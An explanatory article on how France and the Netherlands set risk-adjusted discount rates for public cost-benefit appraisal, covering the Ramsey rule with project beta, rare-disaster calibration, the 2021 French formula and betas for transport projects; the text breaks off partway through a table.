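# Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates in French and Dutch Public Appraisal, and What They Imply for AI Safety Measures

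## How a project's link to the economy changes its discount rate

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to help decide whether to build a railway, raise a dike or tighten a safety rule. An analyst puts a money value on all of a measure's costs and benefits. Because costs mostly come early and benefits late, the analyst converts future amounts to today's value using a discount rate, the yearly rate at which those amounts are scaled down. A project's net present value is its total discounted benefits minus its total discounted costs, and a project with a positive net present value should leave society better off. All rates here are net of inflation.

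Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over long periods. A benefit of €100 in 50 years has a present value of about €61 at 1 percent, €23 at 3 percent and €9 at 5 percent.

Most governments apply one discount rate to every project. France and the Netherlands both start with a risk-free rate, which applies to benefits whose size does not depend on the economy, and add a premium for risk that a project shares with the whole economy. France varies the premium from project to project, while the Netherlands has a standard rate with two exceptions: a higher rate, mainly for the benefits of relieving congestion, and a lower one for certain fixed costs. This choice matters for any measure meant to prevent or soften a disaster, including public spending and regulation to address disasters caused by artificial intelligence. If the benefit arrives when people are poorest, there is a case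 for discounting it less, perhaps even at a negative rate, so that a later euro counts for more than a present one, though the strength of that case depends on where the premium comes from.

### Two projects with the same expected benefit

Suppose consumption per head is 100 today and will be either 120 (a boom) or 80 (a slump) next year, with equal odds. A toll road pays €100 in the boom and nothing in the slump, while an emergency fuel reserve does the reverse. Each has an expected benefit of €50.

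An extra euro means more to people who have little. Risk aversion, or gamma (γ), measures how fast the value of an extra euro falls as people get richer. That value is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, so at γ = 2, doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter. With γ = 2 in the example, an extra euro is worth 0.69 of a euro today in the boom and 1.56 in the slump. The road is therefore worth about €35 and the reserve about €78.

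A guaranteed €50 would be worth about €56, even though consumption does not grow on average, because the slump raises the value of a euro by more than the boom lowers it. Uncertainty alone therefore makes a safe benefit more attractive. The one-year discount rates are 44 percent for the road, −11 percent for the guaranteed payment and −36 percent for the reserve. Real economies do not swing by a fifth every year, and real adjustments are far smaller, but the ranking holds generally. Deborah Lucas, in *Reflections on What Financial Economics Can and Can't Teach Us*, argues for adjusting public discount rates on the grounds that resources are worth more when goods are scarce.

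### Deriving the rate

Gollier (2013), in *A theory of rational short-termism with uncertain betas*, sets out the standard derivation. Society's welfare is the sum of people's utility in all years, with utility t years ahead multiplied by e^(−δt), where delta (δ) stands for impatience. If consumption is c₀ today and c_t in year t, an uncertain benefit F_t has the present value

PV = e^(−δt) · E[F_t · (c_t/c₀)^(−γ)]

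where E means the expected value. The discount rate r is the number that gives the same answer when the analyst applies it to the expected benefit alone:

PV = e^(−rt) · E[F_t]

The next ingredient is the link between the benefit and the economy. Let

F_t = ξ · (c_t/c₀)^β

Here beta (β) is the percentage change in the project's benefits when consumption per head is 1 percent higher. The factor ξ has a mean of 1 and covers everything about the project that is independent of the economy.

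Finally, suppose the yearly growth of log consumption is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and independent from one year to the next. For a normal variable x with mean m and variance s², the expected value of e^(ax) is e^(am + a²s²/2). Using this twice gives

E[F_t] = exp[(βμ + β²σ²/2) · t]

E[F_t · (c_t/c₀)^(−γ)] = exp[((β − γ)μ + (β − γ)²σ²/2) · t]

The discount rate is δ plus the difference between the two yearly growth rates in these exponents. The terms in βμ and β² cancel, which leaves

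r = δ + γμ − γ²σ²/2 + βγσ²

Delta reflects impatience, the weight a benefit loses merely by coming later. Frank Ramsey, after whom the rule is named, thought zero was the most defensible value on moral grounds. The wealth effect, γμ, reflects that people will probably be richer in the future, so an extra euro will mean less to them. The negative term, γ²σ²/2, reflects precaution, the effect that made the certain €50 worth €56. These three terms make up the risk-free rate. The remaining term is the project's beta multiplied by the risk premium, γσ².

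The Dutch government's advisory group on discounting, the Werkgroep discontovoet (2025), writes the rule with the growth rate of expected consumption, g = μ + σ²/2, in place of μ. The precaution term is then larger, at γ(γ + 1)σ²/2, but the wealth effect increases by the same amount, so the total is unchanged.

An illustration in the same report assumes no impatience, γ = 2, growth of 1.8 percent and a standard deviation of 3.6 percent. The wealth effect is 3.6 percent and the precautionary effect subtracts 0.26 percentage points, giving a risk-free rate of 3.34 percent. The risk premium is also 0.26 percent, so the discount rate is 3.6 percent for a project with a beta of 1 and 3.08 percent for one with a beta of −1. With these numbers, beta has little effect on the discount rate, which would reach zero only at a beta of about −13.

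The risk premium in financial markets is much higher than the simple formula predicts, and the formula doesn't fit the risk-free rate either. *Taux d'actualisation et rémunération du capital* (Gollier, 2015) cites a premium of around 6 percent on American markets over the past century, with real risk-free rates of about 1 percent in the United States and −1 percent in France. One proposed fix, developed by the economist Robert Barro, adds rare economic catastrophes to the ordinary fluctuations. *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* (Gollier, 2025) models an economy with a 1.7 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that cuts consumption by 19.5 percent on average. With γ = 3, the model gives a risk-free rate of 0.86 percent and a premium of 2.22 percent. With the same γ and overall volatility, the formula γσ² would give a premium of only 0.23 percent.

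On this account, most of the premium compensates for exposure to a few terrible years, and a beta of about −0.4 is enough to bring the discount rate to zero. But the Dutch group repeats a warning from the economist Ian Martin that results from catastrophe models are very sensitive to small changes in parameters that are hard to estimate.

### Beta also changes the expected benefit

The benefits of a project with a beta of 1 rise and fall in step with consumption. With a beta above 1, they swing more than consumption does, and with a beta of 0, they are unrelated to consumption. A negative beta means the benefits are larger in bad times, so the project works as a hedge and is discounted at less than the risk-free rate.

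According to Cherbonnier and Gollier's *Risk-adjusted Social Discount Rates*, a project that adds capacity to produce a good has a positive beta if people buy more of that good as they get richer, and a negative beta if they buy less of it.

The derivation also shows that expected benefits grow at βμ + β²σ²/2 a year, so beta affects both the forecast and the discount rate. The table uses the numbers from the Dutch illustration for a benefit that would be worth €100 in 50 years if consumption stayed at today's level. Rates are continuously compounded.

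| Beta | Discount rate | Yearly growth of expected benefit | Expected benefit in year 50 | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.08% | −1.74% | €42 | €9 |
| 0 | 3.34% | 0% | €100 | €19 |
| 1 | 3.60% | 1.86% | €254 | €42 |
| 2 | 3.86% | 3.86% | €689 | €100 |

The hedge has the lowest discount rate and also the lowest present value. Gollier notes that if two projects have the same expected benefits, the one with the lower beta is worth more. But in a growing economy, projects that differ only in beta will have different expected benefits. A benefit that shrinks as people get richer will probably shrink a good deal in 50 years. In the formula, a higher beta raises present value whenever μ exceeds (γ − β)σ², which is true in every row of the table. Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, in *The Climate Beta* (2017), find the same pattern for cuts in carbon emissions, where the larger expected benefit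 outweighs the higher rate.

The analyst therefore has to adjust the discount rate and the benefit forecast together. An analyst who gives a hedge a low rate but forecasts constant benefits credits it for providing benefits in bad times while ignoring that growth makes those times less likely. The opposite mistake is to apply the full risk premium to a high-beta project while leaving growth out of its benefit forecast.

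Choosing a discount rate is harder when the project's beta is unknown, the case Gollier studies in his 2013 paper. Over short periods, the analyst can use the average of the plausible betas. Over long periods, high betas go together with high expected benefits, so the cases that contribute most to the forecast are also the riskiest. In most circumstances, the appropriate beta therefore rises with the horizon towards the largest plausible value. If beliefs about beta follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and growth has a volatility of 4 percent, the formula breaks down at 625 years, where the discount rate goes to plus or minus infinity, depending on which effect dominates.

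### Why spreading risk over taxpayers is not enough

The factor ξ, which stands for risk specific to the project, has dropped out of the discount rate. An example of such risk is rock that turns out harder than the geologists expected. Arrow and Lind's classic argument, in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), is that the state can ignore even a large risk of this kind if it spreads the risk over a great many taxpayers, because the total cost of bearing it becomes insignificant. A passage from their paper, quoted in Gardner's *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (1979), makes clear that the result depends on many people sharing each project, not on the state having many projects.

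For example, a project might gain or lose €1 billion with equal odds, shared equally among people who each consume €25,000 a year, with γ = 2. If 100,000 people share it, each risks €10,000 and would pay €4,000 to avoid the gamble, or €400 million in total. If ten million people share it, each risks €100 and would pay €0.40, or €4 million in total. The total keeps falling as the number of people grows.

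If the project instead gains its billion only when everyone's consumption is 4 percent above normal, and loses it when consumption is 4 percent below, each person's €100 gain comes when a euro is worth 0.92 of its normal value, and the €100 loss when it is worth 1.09. That costs each of the ten million people about €8, or €80 million together. Sharing the project among twenty million people halves the cost per person but doubles the number who bear it, so the total is still €80 million. Economists call this systematic risk, meaning risk that moves with the whole economy and can't be removed by spreading it. A project that gained when consumption was low and lost when it was high would be worth €80 million more than its average result.

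Arrow and Lind were aware of this limit and, in a passage Gollier quotes, made it a condition that returns be "independent of other components of national income". According to Lucas's review, *Valuation of Government Policies and Projects*, they defended this condition as plausible for many government investments. The review also covers the dispute with economists who wanted the state to use market prices for risk. Agnar Sandmo showed in 1972 that the two sides differed only over whether public and private returns move together, and judged that they probably do in modern Europe and the United States.

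Taxes make independence even harder to achieve. In *A note on the arrow-lind theorem* (1977), Foldes and Rees give the example of an irrigation project that raises farmers' incomes. The state taxes those incomes, so the project's results affect the public budget in a way that the theorem assumes does not happen.

Baumstark and Gollier, in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (2014), accept the theorem for benefits independent of systematic risk and call its wider use a mistake. They add that this mistake helped expand the public sector in several Western countries. That historical claim needs separate evidence, but the objection to the theorem's wider use doesn't depend on it.

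Lucas argues that lenders accept low interest from governments because taxpayers take the losses first, through higher taxes or reduced services, so a low borrowing rate does not mean that risk costs a government little. The same review reports that in 2010 the American federal budget recorded savings of about $14 billion on new lending under several credit programmes, because the accounting rules left out the risk that defaults cluster when the economy is weak. With a charge for that risk, the programmes together cost about $32 billion.

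Gollier's 2025 paper estimates that using a single discount rate causes a welfare loss equivalent to a permanent 15 to 45 percent cut in consumption. This assumes that everyone, including private investors, ignores beta, so the estimate is a poor guide to the loss from public appraisal alone. Project-specific rates also have a drawback, because someone has to estimate the betas. Norway used such rates for large public investments from 1997 to 2012. An official report then warned that the room for judgement let interested parties choose assumptions that favoured their projects, and recommended a single rate of 4 percent.

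### Consumption betas and stock-market betas

The beta in the formula above measures how a project's benefits move with consumption, whereas beta in the capital asset pricing model, a standard tool of corporate finance, measures how an asset's return moves with that of the stock market. Share prices swing much more than consumption does. Gollier takes the consumption beta of shares as a whole to be around 3, so a premium of 2.2 percent for an asset with a consumption beta of 1 becomes 6.6 percent for shares. On that basis, a company with a stock-market beta of 0.5 might have a consumption beta of 1.5 and need a premium of 3.3 percent. An analyst who multiplies 0.5 by 2.2 percent would get only 1.1 percent.

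Debt also distorts betas estimated from share prices. If a company finances half its assets by borrowing, a 10 percent fall in the value of the assets wipes out 20 percent of the shareholders' stake, so the beta of its shares overstates the beta of its assets. Analysts can correct for this more easily than for a poor match between the public project and any traded company. Markets do not price effects such as climate damage at all.

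Gollier also estimates betas for 49 American industries by comparing share returns with growth in real output per head from 1930 to 2018. Healthcare has the lowest beta, at 0.02, followed by defence at 0.21. Transport has a beta of 1.44 and real estate 2.15. The simple average is about 1.2, well below the 3 that the same paper assumes for shares as a whole, so any conversion between the two kinds of beta is rough.

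Lucas and Gollier disagree over which kind of evidence should set public rates. Lucas prefers market prices, because outsiders can check them and analysts need not agree on a value for γ. Lucas points out that with γ = 5, the formula gives a premium of 0.3 percent if volatility is 2.5 percent, as it is for national consumption, but a premium of 5 percent if volatility is 10 percent, which is typical for an individual. Gollier prefers a welfare calculation, arguing that many investors are short-sighted and future generations do not trade. Gollier's 2015 note warns against combining a risk-free rate from one method with a premium from the other, since operators and funders would each pick the mixture that suited them.

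### Benefits that arrive in disasters

Gollier objects that a single discount rate ignores the insurance value of earthquake-resistant building, spare capacity for treating patients in a pandemic, and strategic oil reserves. A rate that depends on beta would count that value, which Cherbonnier and Gollier (2023), in *Fixing Our Public Discounting Systems*, regard as one of the main reasons to adopt it. According to Lucas, the implied discount rate on a claim that insures against economy-wide risk is often below the risk-free rate and can even be negative.

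Lucas adds, however, that no constant rate can value such claims accurately. Suppose a disaster cuts consumption by a fifth. With γ = 3, a euro received in the disaster is worth 1.95 times as much as a euro received in the same year without one, however far off that year is. Expressed as a yearly rate, this factor lowers the discount rate by 6.7 percentage points for a disaster ten years away, but by only 1.3 points for one 50 years away. A fixed negative beta lowers the rate by the same amount at both horizons, so it misvalues the euro in at least one of these cases.

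It is also unclear which measures should get a lower discount rate. A disaster can ruin a town but barely reduce national consumption, and taxpayers can then spread the risk, as Arrow and Lind described. A richer country also has more for a disaster to destroy, so the benefit of protection may grow with consumption, which would raise beta. A measure that pays off in a disaster has a negative beta only if the disaster reduces national consumption enough to outweigh this effect.

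## France: the Quinet report and the revision of 2021

French law requires a cost-benefit appraisal of any civil investment project that receives more than €20 million from the state and its agencies. Above €100 million, independent experts review the appraisal, according to the French government's *Évaluation des grands projets d'investissement publics*, an annex to the 2026 budget bill. The discount rate comes from a series of official reports, whose history Jincheng Ni and Joël Maurice trace in a supplement to the state's appraisal handbook, Gostner and Ni's *Guide de l’évaluation socioéconomique des investissements publics* (2023). Between 1985 and 2021, the rate for an ordinary project fell from 8 percent to 3.2 percent, and the formula came to include beta.

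### From 8 percent to 4 percent

The Commissariat général du Plan, the state planning agency, set the 8 percent rate in 1985. It estimated that industrial capital earned 6 percent at the margin, then added 2 points so that public projects would not displace private ones with a higher return. The 2 points applied to every project alike, so they did not reflect beta.

At 8 percent, a benefit of €100 in 30 years is worth €10 today. In early 2003, government inspectors auditing large transport projects questioned the rejection of many long-lived schemes that had a negative net present value because of this rate. By then, 8 percent was also far above real interest rates.

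In 2005 an expert group under Daniel Lebègue proposed a rate of 4 percent for the first 30 years, declining towards 2 percent for very distant benefits. At 4 percent, the same €100 was worth €31. The group based its rate on the Ramsey rule instead of the return on industrial capital and described it as risk-free. It told analysts to account for risk explicitly in each project's net present value, but did not examine in depth how to do so.

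### The Gollier and Quinet reports

Christian Gollier chaired the next group, which in 2011 recommended a premium for systematic risk, positive for projects that move with the economy and negative for hedges.

A group under the economist Émile Quinet put numbers on this in 2013:

r = 2.5% + β × 2% until 2070

r = 1.5% + β × 3% after 2070

Beta here is measured against GDP per head, which stands in for consumption. The lower risk-free rate and higher premium after 2070 reflect greater uncertainty about growth. At a beta of 1 the two changes cancel, leaving the rate at 4.5 percent in both periods. At a beta of −1 the rate drops from 0.5 percent to −1.5 percent. The 2013 system already allowed negative rates, for betas below −1.25 until 2070 and below −0.5 afterwards.

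Because the system was new, Quinet's group also asked for calculations at a single rate of 4.5 percent during a transitional period, and in practice that rate remained in use. Ni and Maurice report that analysts rarely varied the premium from project to project, and object that 4.5 percent did not reflect the long-term and counter-cyclical character of public investment in health.

### The calibration dispute of 2020

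Quinet's group wanted the figures revised every five years. This became the job of an expert committee that France Stratégie, then the government's policy analysis agency, had helped to set up in 2017 under the economist Roger Guesnerie. In June 2020 Maurice, who sat on the committee, presented several options, recorded in the minutes, France Stratégie's *Réunion plénière du 16 juin 2020* (2020). The table reproduces these options and adds the implied rate at a beta of −1. All figures except gamma are percentages.

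| Option | Impatience (δ) | Gamma (γ) | Growth (μ) | Volatility (σ) | Risk premium (γσ²) | Rate at beta −1 | Rate at beta 0 | Rate at beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinet, 2013 | – | – | – | – | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| January 2020 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| a | 1.0 | 2 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| b | 0.8 | 2 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
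| c | 0.8 | 2 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| d | 0.8 | 2 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Options b, c and d differ only in volatility, and all give 3 percent for an ordinary project with a beta of 1. With gamma at 2, the precaution term γ²σ²/2 equals the premium γσ², so higher volatility lowers the risk-free rate by as much as it raises the premium. For a project that works as a hedge, the rate falls from 2 percent to −1 percent as volatility rises across these options.

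Only option b keeps Quinet's 2 percent premium. With γ at 2, γσ² equals 2 percent only if the variance σ² is 1 percent, which means a volatility of 10 percent. If annual growth were normally distributed, it would then fall outside a range of about −9 to +11 percent in roughly one year out of three.

French GDP per head has been much less volatile, even with two world wars included. Maurice used a series from 1820 to 2016 compiled by Gilbert Cette of the Banque de France and colleagues. Its variance is 0.374 percent over the whole period and 0.475 percent from 1913, which give premiums of about 0.75 and 0.95 percent at gamma 2. From 1973, the variance is only 0.023 percent and the premium is close to zero.

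Several members wanted a high premium anyway, and Gollier proposed 2 percent. Jean-Paul Nicolaï agreed, arguing that it is proper to choose parameters using both prior beliefs and past observations. He also thought GDP was too narrow, since the aggregate behind the Ramsey rule should cover everything that matters to welfare. The official value of avoided carbon emissions had changed greatly over twenty years, which suggested to him that this wider aggregate was more volatile than GDP. Alain Trannoy suggested a gamma of 3 and volatility of 7 percent, for a premium of 1.5 percent.

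The risk-free rate was also in dispute. Gollier wanted to use the European Central Bank's risk-free rate for the first 20 years, and Dominique Bureau proposed that rate plus beta times 2 percent, so that public and private investment would face consistent returns. Guesnerie pointed out that the committee was following the Ramsey approach, which assumes no link between social values and market prices. Bureau's formula would have combined a market risk-free rate with a premium the committee chose, a mixture much like the one Gollier had warned against in his 2015 note. Katheline Schubert argued for assuming near-zero growth because of the Covid crisis.

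Luc Baumstark worried about lobbying over betas and wanted limits on the values that project sponsors could use. Quinet and Trannoy called for standard values for each sector. These were also practical objections to a high premium, because the higher the premium, the more a sponsor gains from a favourable beta.

Guesnerie concluded that the risk premium should be higher than Maurice's series implied, with volatility between 5 and 10 percent "without reaching 10", and that the rate of impatience should probably be lower.

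### Rare disasters and the 2021 formula

The committee eventually justified a high risk premium by the possibility of rare disasters, following Barro. It modelled growth in GDP per head as the sum of two independent parts, a normally distributed variable and an occasional disaster.

Barro and Tao Jin had estimated the disaster figures in 2011. A disaster has a 3.83 percent chance of occurring each year, or about once in 26 years, and cuts GDP per head by roughly 10 percent or more. Its size follows a Pareto distribution, in which very large losses are rare but much more likely than under a normal distribution. With the committee's parameter of 6.86, the average disaster cuts GDP per head by about 21 percent.

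The other inputs were more a matter of choice. The committee took its growth rate of 1.15 percent from a scenario by the Conseil d'orientation des retraites, the state's pensions advisory council. The variance in that scenario was only 0.038 percent, so the committee instead used the 0.475 percent observed between 1913 and 2016, the highest variance among the periods it had examined. Members voted on impatience and settled on 0.435 percent. The committee raised gamma from 2 to 2.478 because, as Ni and Maurice explain, this value was needed to keep the premium at 2 percent.

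So the model showed that a premium of about 2 percent is compatible with French volatility and a moderate gamma if disasters resemble those in Barro and Jin's data, but it did not independently confirm the 2 percent figure. Disasters make up about two thirds of the variance in the calibrated model and account for 1.16 of the 1.58 percentage points by which the discount rate rises between a beta of 0 and a beta of 1.

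The handbook goes further and maintains that no value of gamma can produce both a low risk-free rate and a high premium in the simple formula. However, with the committee's own variance, growth and impatience, a gamma of about 4.2 gives a premium of 2 percent and a risk-free rate of 1.1 percent. But at that gamma, doubling someone's consumption would cut the value of an extra euro to about a nineteenth, compared with a quarter at a gamma of 2. The case for the disaster model is that it avoids such strong risk aversion.

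On 24 June 2021 the committee adopted its opinion, which recommends

r = 1.2% + β × 2%

for 2021 to 2070. The opinion pairs this with a formula for the yearly growth of a project's expected benefits:

ν = β × 1.15% + (β²/2) × 0.9%

If the beta is unknown, analysts should assume it is 1. The discount rate is then 3.2 percent and expected benefits grow by 1.6 percent a year.

Both formulas are straight-line approximations of the model, in which the discount rate is a curved function of beta. To make present values as accurate as possible, the committee chose coefficients that fit the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate of benefits. The next table compares the formulas with the model's exact results.

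| Beta | Discount rate: model | Discount rate: formula | Benefit growth: model | Benefit growth: formula | Difference: model | Difference: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.13% | −0.80% | −0.89% | −0.70% | −0.24% | −0.10% |
| −0.5 | 0.25% | 0.20% | −0.51% | −0.46% | 0.76% | 0.66% |
| 0 | 1.32% | 1.20% | 0% | 0% | 1.32% | 1.20% |
| 1 | 2.90% | 3.20% | 1.37% | 1.60% | 1.53% | 1.60% |
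| 2 | 4.05% | 5.20% | 3.12% | 4.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% |

At a beta of 2, the official discount rate is more than one percentage point too high, but official benefit growth is too high by almost as much, so the errors largely offset each other. They may not offset if an analyst combines the committee's rate with a benefit forecast from another source. The 0.9 percent in the growth formula also comes from the fitting. It replaces the variance in the standard formula and corresponds to volatility of 9.5 percent, close to the figure Guesnerie had not wanted to reach.

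### A benefit 25 years away

Suppose three projects would each provide a benefit of €100 in 25 years if GDP per head stayed at today's level. They differ only in beta. With yearly compounding, the official formulas give the following values.

| Beta | Discount rate | Discount factor | Expected benefit in year 25 | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.8% | 1.222 | €84 | €103 |
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.742 | €100 | €74 |
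| 1 | 3.2% | 0.455 | €149 | €68 |

Based on the discount factors alone, a euro from the hedge counts for 2.7 times as much as a euro from the ordinary project. Once benefit growth is included, the hedge is worth only about 1.5 times as much as the project. The hedge's expected benefit shrinks by 0.7 percent a year because the country will probably get richer, while the negative discount rate adds 0.8 percent a year. These effects nearly cancel, so the present value is close to the original €100.

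Applying the factor of 1.222 to a constant €100 would give €122, almost a fifth too much. But if the forecast already allows for the effect of growth on the project's benefits, applying ν as well would count that effect twice.

In the Dutch illustration, where growth was faster and risk carried little weight, the hedge had the lowest present value. Under the French formulas it has the highest of the three. The difference between the discount rate and benefit growth is

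r − ν = 1.2% + β × 0.85% − β² × 0.45%

This is largest, and present value therefore lowest, at a beta of about 0.94, very close to the French default of 1. For a measure with a true beta of −1, the default gives a present value of €68 instead of €103, even if the analyst applies the growth formula correctly. With a constant forecast, the default gives €46.

### Rates after 2070

The 2021 opinion left the period after 2070 for later work. In June 2022 Maurice presented three variants for the century from 2071, which appear in France Stratégie's *Réunion plénière du 28 juin 2022* (2022). Each has average growth of 1.15 percent, with a high and a low path around it.

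| Variant | Low and high growth | Discount rate | Rate is negative below a beta of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58% and 1.73% | 0.6% + β × 2.5% | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0% and 2.30% | −0.5% + β × 3.4% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.27% and 2.03% | β × 3.0% | 0 |

Uncertainty about long-run growth has a much larger effect than year-to-year fluctuations, which partly offset each other. After a century at the growth rates in variant 1, people would be either 1.8 or 5.6 times as rich. With gamma at 2.478, an extra euro would be worth about 17 times as much on the low path as on the high one. The risk-free rate falls because a guaranteed benefit also arrives on the low path, where it is worth more. A benefit that grows with the economy arrives mostly on the high path, so the premium rises.

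Maurice recommended variant 1 in May 2023 as the closest to foreign practice. Its formula for benefit growth is ν = β × 1.15% + (β²/2) × 1.1%. According to France Stratégie's *Réunion plénière du 15 mai 2023* (2023), members raised two difficulties. The first was that the proposal assumes a project's beta will stay the same after 2070, although betas are hard to estimate even now and the structure of the economy will certainly change.

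The other issue was negative rates. The discount rate drops below zero at betas under −0.6 in the 2021 formula and under about −0.24 in the proposal, so the proposal would give even a mild hedge a negative rate. According to the minutes, a negative rate gives priority to the distant future, and negative real interest rates on safe assets have been rare and could count as an anomaly.

The comparison with safe assets is weak because a safe asset has a beta of 0, and the proposed rate at that beta is still 0.6 percent. Accepting a negative rate on a hedge is more like buying insurance, which people will do even when the premium exceeds their expected loss.

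The worry about the distant future is better founded, but looking only at the discount rate exaggerates the problem. Later benefits gain weight only if the rate is lower than the growth rate of expected benefits. Under the 2021 formulas, this requires a beta below about −0.94, whereas the discount rate itself turns negative below −0.6. Under the proposal, later benefits gain weight at a beta below about −0.38. At a beta of −1, the proposed rate is −1.9 percent and benefit growth is −0.6 percent, so the two no longer nearly cancel as they do before 2070. Each further year of delay would raise the present value by about 1.3 percent, and over the century to 2170 it would almost quadruple. This result depends on a beta that nobody can observe and a growth range that Maurice assumed.

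The committee did not adopt the proposal at that meeting. It agreed to consult members in writing before sending anything on.

### The rule in 2026

The 2021 opinion was a recommendation, which the committee suggested the administration turn into instructions for planners of public projects. The 2023 handbook includes the recommendation. In *Méthodologies de prise en compte d’évènements à des échéances différentes*, a report for an advisory body at the economy ministry, Desfosses, Hennion and Kahn (2025) give the discount rate in force as 1.2 percent plus beta times 2 percent. They also find that appraisals outside the most mature sectors, mainly transport, set beta to 1 because nobody can calculate it.

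A new scientific council under the economist Marc Fleurbaey has since taken over the methodological work. In May 2025 it endorsed an official carbon value that rises at the discount rate of 3.2 percent a year, as recorded in *Avis du CS ESE sur la valeur de l'action pour le climat* (2025) from the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, the successor to France Stratégie. *Taux d'actualisation pour les projets de prévention d'inondation* (Maurice, Ni and colleagues, September 2025), a working paper for the ecology ministry, still uses the 2021 formulas up to 2070 and describes changes for later years as under examination.

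On this evidence, an appraisal in 2026 should use a discount rate of 1.2 percent plus beta times 2 percent for benefits up to 2070, or 3.2 percent if the beta is unknown. Quinet's group intended the single rate for a transition period, but it is still in use, at a lower level.

The discount rates may well fall again. Desfosses and colleagues point out that the growth assumption dates from 2020 and that the pensions council has since lowered its forecast of productivity growth from 1.3 to 1 percent. In the council's 2020 scenarios, that change alone reduces growth in GDP per head from 1.15 to 0.91 percent. With the committee's gamma, this would lower every discount rate by about 0.6 percentage points, and rates before 2070 would turn negative at a beta of about −0.3.

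The 2013 formula has no settled replacement for benefits after 2070. Maurice and colleagues accept extending the 2021 formulas by a few years for projects that run slightly past that date, but this does not cover a benefit in 2120. Returning to the 2013 formula in 2071 would raise the risk-free rate from 1.2 to 1.5 percent, even though greater uncertainty about growth is a reason to lower it. At a beta of −1, the rate after 2070 is −0.8 percent under an extended 2021 formula, −1.5 percent under the 2013 formula and −1.9 percent under Maurice's proposal. An appraisal of a very long-lived hedge should therefore report results for all three rates.

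## Transport projects: estimating a beta and using it

Analysts have applied project betas mainly in transport, largely because few other sectors calculate a net present value at all. The Commissariat général à l'investissement, the French agency in charge of independent reviews, counted 44 projects up to the end of 2016. According to its provisional note, *L'usage des bêtas socio-économiques dans l'évaluation socio-économique des projets d'investissements publics* (2017), all 12 transport appraisals included a net present value, but none of the 16 hospital appraisals or the 10 in higher education and research did. Reviewers calculated one themselves for a research project.

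### The French betas

Quinet's group published betas for transport only. According to the Werkgroep discontovoet, French experts derived them from how strongly traffic and the value of travel time each respond to GDP. When a benefit is a quantity multiplied by a unit value, its elasticity is the sum of their two elasticities. If a 1 percent rise in income raises traffic by 1.1 percent and the value of an hour saved by 0.7 percent, the value of time savings rises by about 1.8 percent.

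The table lists the betas in the French project files and the discount rates they imply under the 2013 formula then in force (for years up to 2070) and under the current formula.

| Beta | Applied to | Example | Rate, 2013 formula | Rate, 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Investment costs | Grand Paris Express (metro) | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 | Carbon | Grand Paris Express | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 1.1 | Urban transport | Grand Paris Express | 4.7% | 3.4% |
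| 1.2 | Regional trains | Serqueux–Gisors line | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 1.4 | Rail freight | Serqueux–Gisors line | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| 1.45 or 1.7 | Passengers on a new high-speed line | GPSO, in the south-west | 5.4% or 5.9% | 4.1% or 4.6% |
| 1.7 | Main benefits of an airport rail link | CDG Express, Paris | 5.9% | 4.6% |

A single project can therefore need three or four discount rates. Investment costs have a low beta because they barely fall in a slump, so they remain a burden when money is scarce. For this reason, spending that still lies ahead is discounted at a lower rate, which raises its present value and makes the project look less worthwhile.

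### Calculated but not put forward

Except for the motorway projects, the transport appraisals included a calculation with betas, though for one rail freight service the reviewers did it. Sponsors did not put these results forward because they were less favourable than those at a uniform 4.5 percent discount rate. The Commissariat général à l'investissement compared the results using an index in which each project's net present value at 4.5 percent equals 100.

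| Project | At 4% | At 4.5% | With betas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Paris Express, line 14 South | 118 | 100 | 84 |
| Grand Paris Express, line 15 West | 126 | 100 | 80 |
| Serqueux–Gisors | – | 100 | 68 |
| CDG Express | 129 | 100 | 62 |
| Grand Paris Express, line 15 East | 134 | 100 | 55 |
| Grand Paris Express, line 17 North | 137 | 100 | 51 |
| GPSO | – | 100 | 43 or 59 |
| Grand Paris Express, line 18 | 146 | 100 | 13 |

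The agency says that for many of those involved, moving from 4 to 4.5 percent matters more than moving from 4.5 percent to betas. Its figures support this for only two of the six projects that have results under all three approaches.

Line 18 loses 87 percent of its net present value, although a beta of 1.1 adds only 0.2 percentage points to the discount rate on its benefits before 2070. Net present value is the difference between two large totals, so a small change in either can remove most of it. The cost beta may explain part of the fall. Discounting a cost ten years away at 3.5 instead of 4.5 percent raises its present value by about 10 percent. For CDG Express, however, the agency reports that discounted costs fell by 1 percent. That would make sense if the analysts carried construction costs forward to a later base year, such as the year of opening.

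Projects outside transport usually used a rate of 4.5 percent, but reviewers of a district heating network chose a beta of 0.5 and asked for further studies. An exploratory study by Pierre Fery for the 2011 Gollier report had suggested betas of 0.11 for education and −0.24 for health. The health beta would have put the rate for a hospital at about 2 percent. The agency pointed out that publishing betas only for transport gave figures and arguments only to those who lost from the change. The projects most likely to gain, including those that protect people in bad times, had no official beta.

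These files predate the 2021 formula, but sponsors face the same incentive because the premium is still 2 percent. A beta of 1.7 raises a project's discount rate by 1.4 percentage points compared with the default beta of 1.

### Different betas for the same road

Betas can also differ widely between projects in the same sector. In *Prise en compte du risque dans l'évaluation des projets de transports*, a contribution to Quinet's work from the state's transport engineering agency, Delache and Le Maître (2013) modelled an improvement to one of two competing roads. They assumed GDP elasticities of 1.1 for traffic, 0.7 for the value of time, 1 for external costs such as pollution, and 0 for tolls, fuel prices and the unit cost of infrastructure.

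With these inputs, benefits minus costs had an elasticity of 0.84, well below the 1.8 for time savings alone. This is partly because richer drivers switch to the faster road, where each vehicle costs more to serve. Delache and Le Maître then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change | Elasticity of benefits minus costs |
|---|---|
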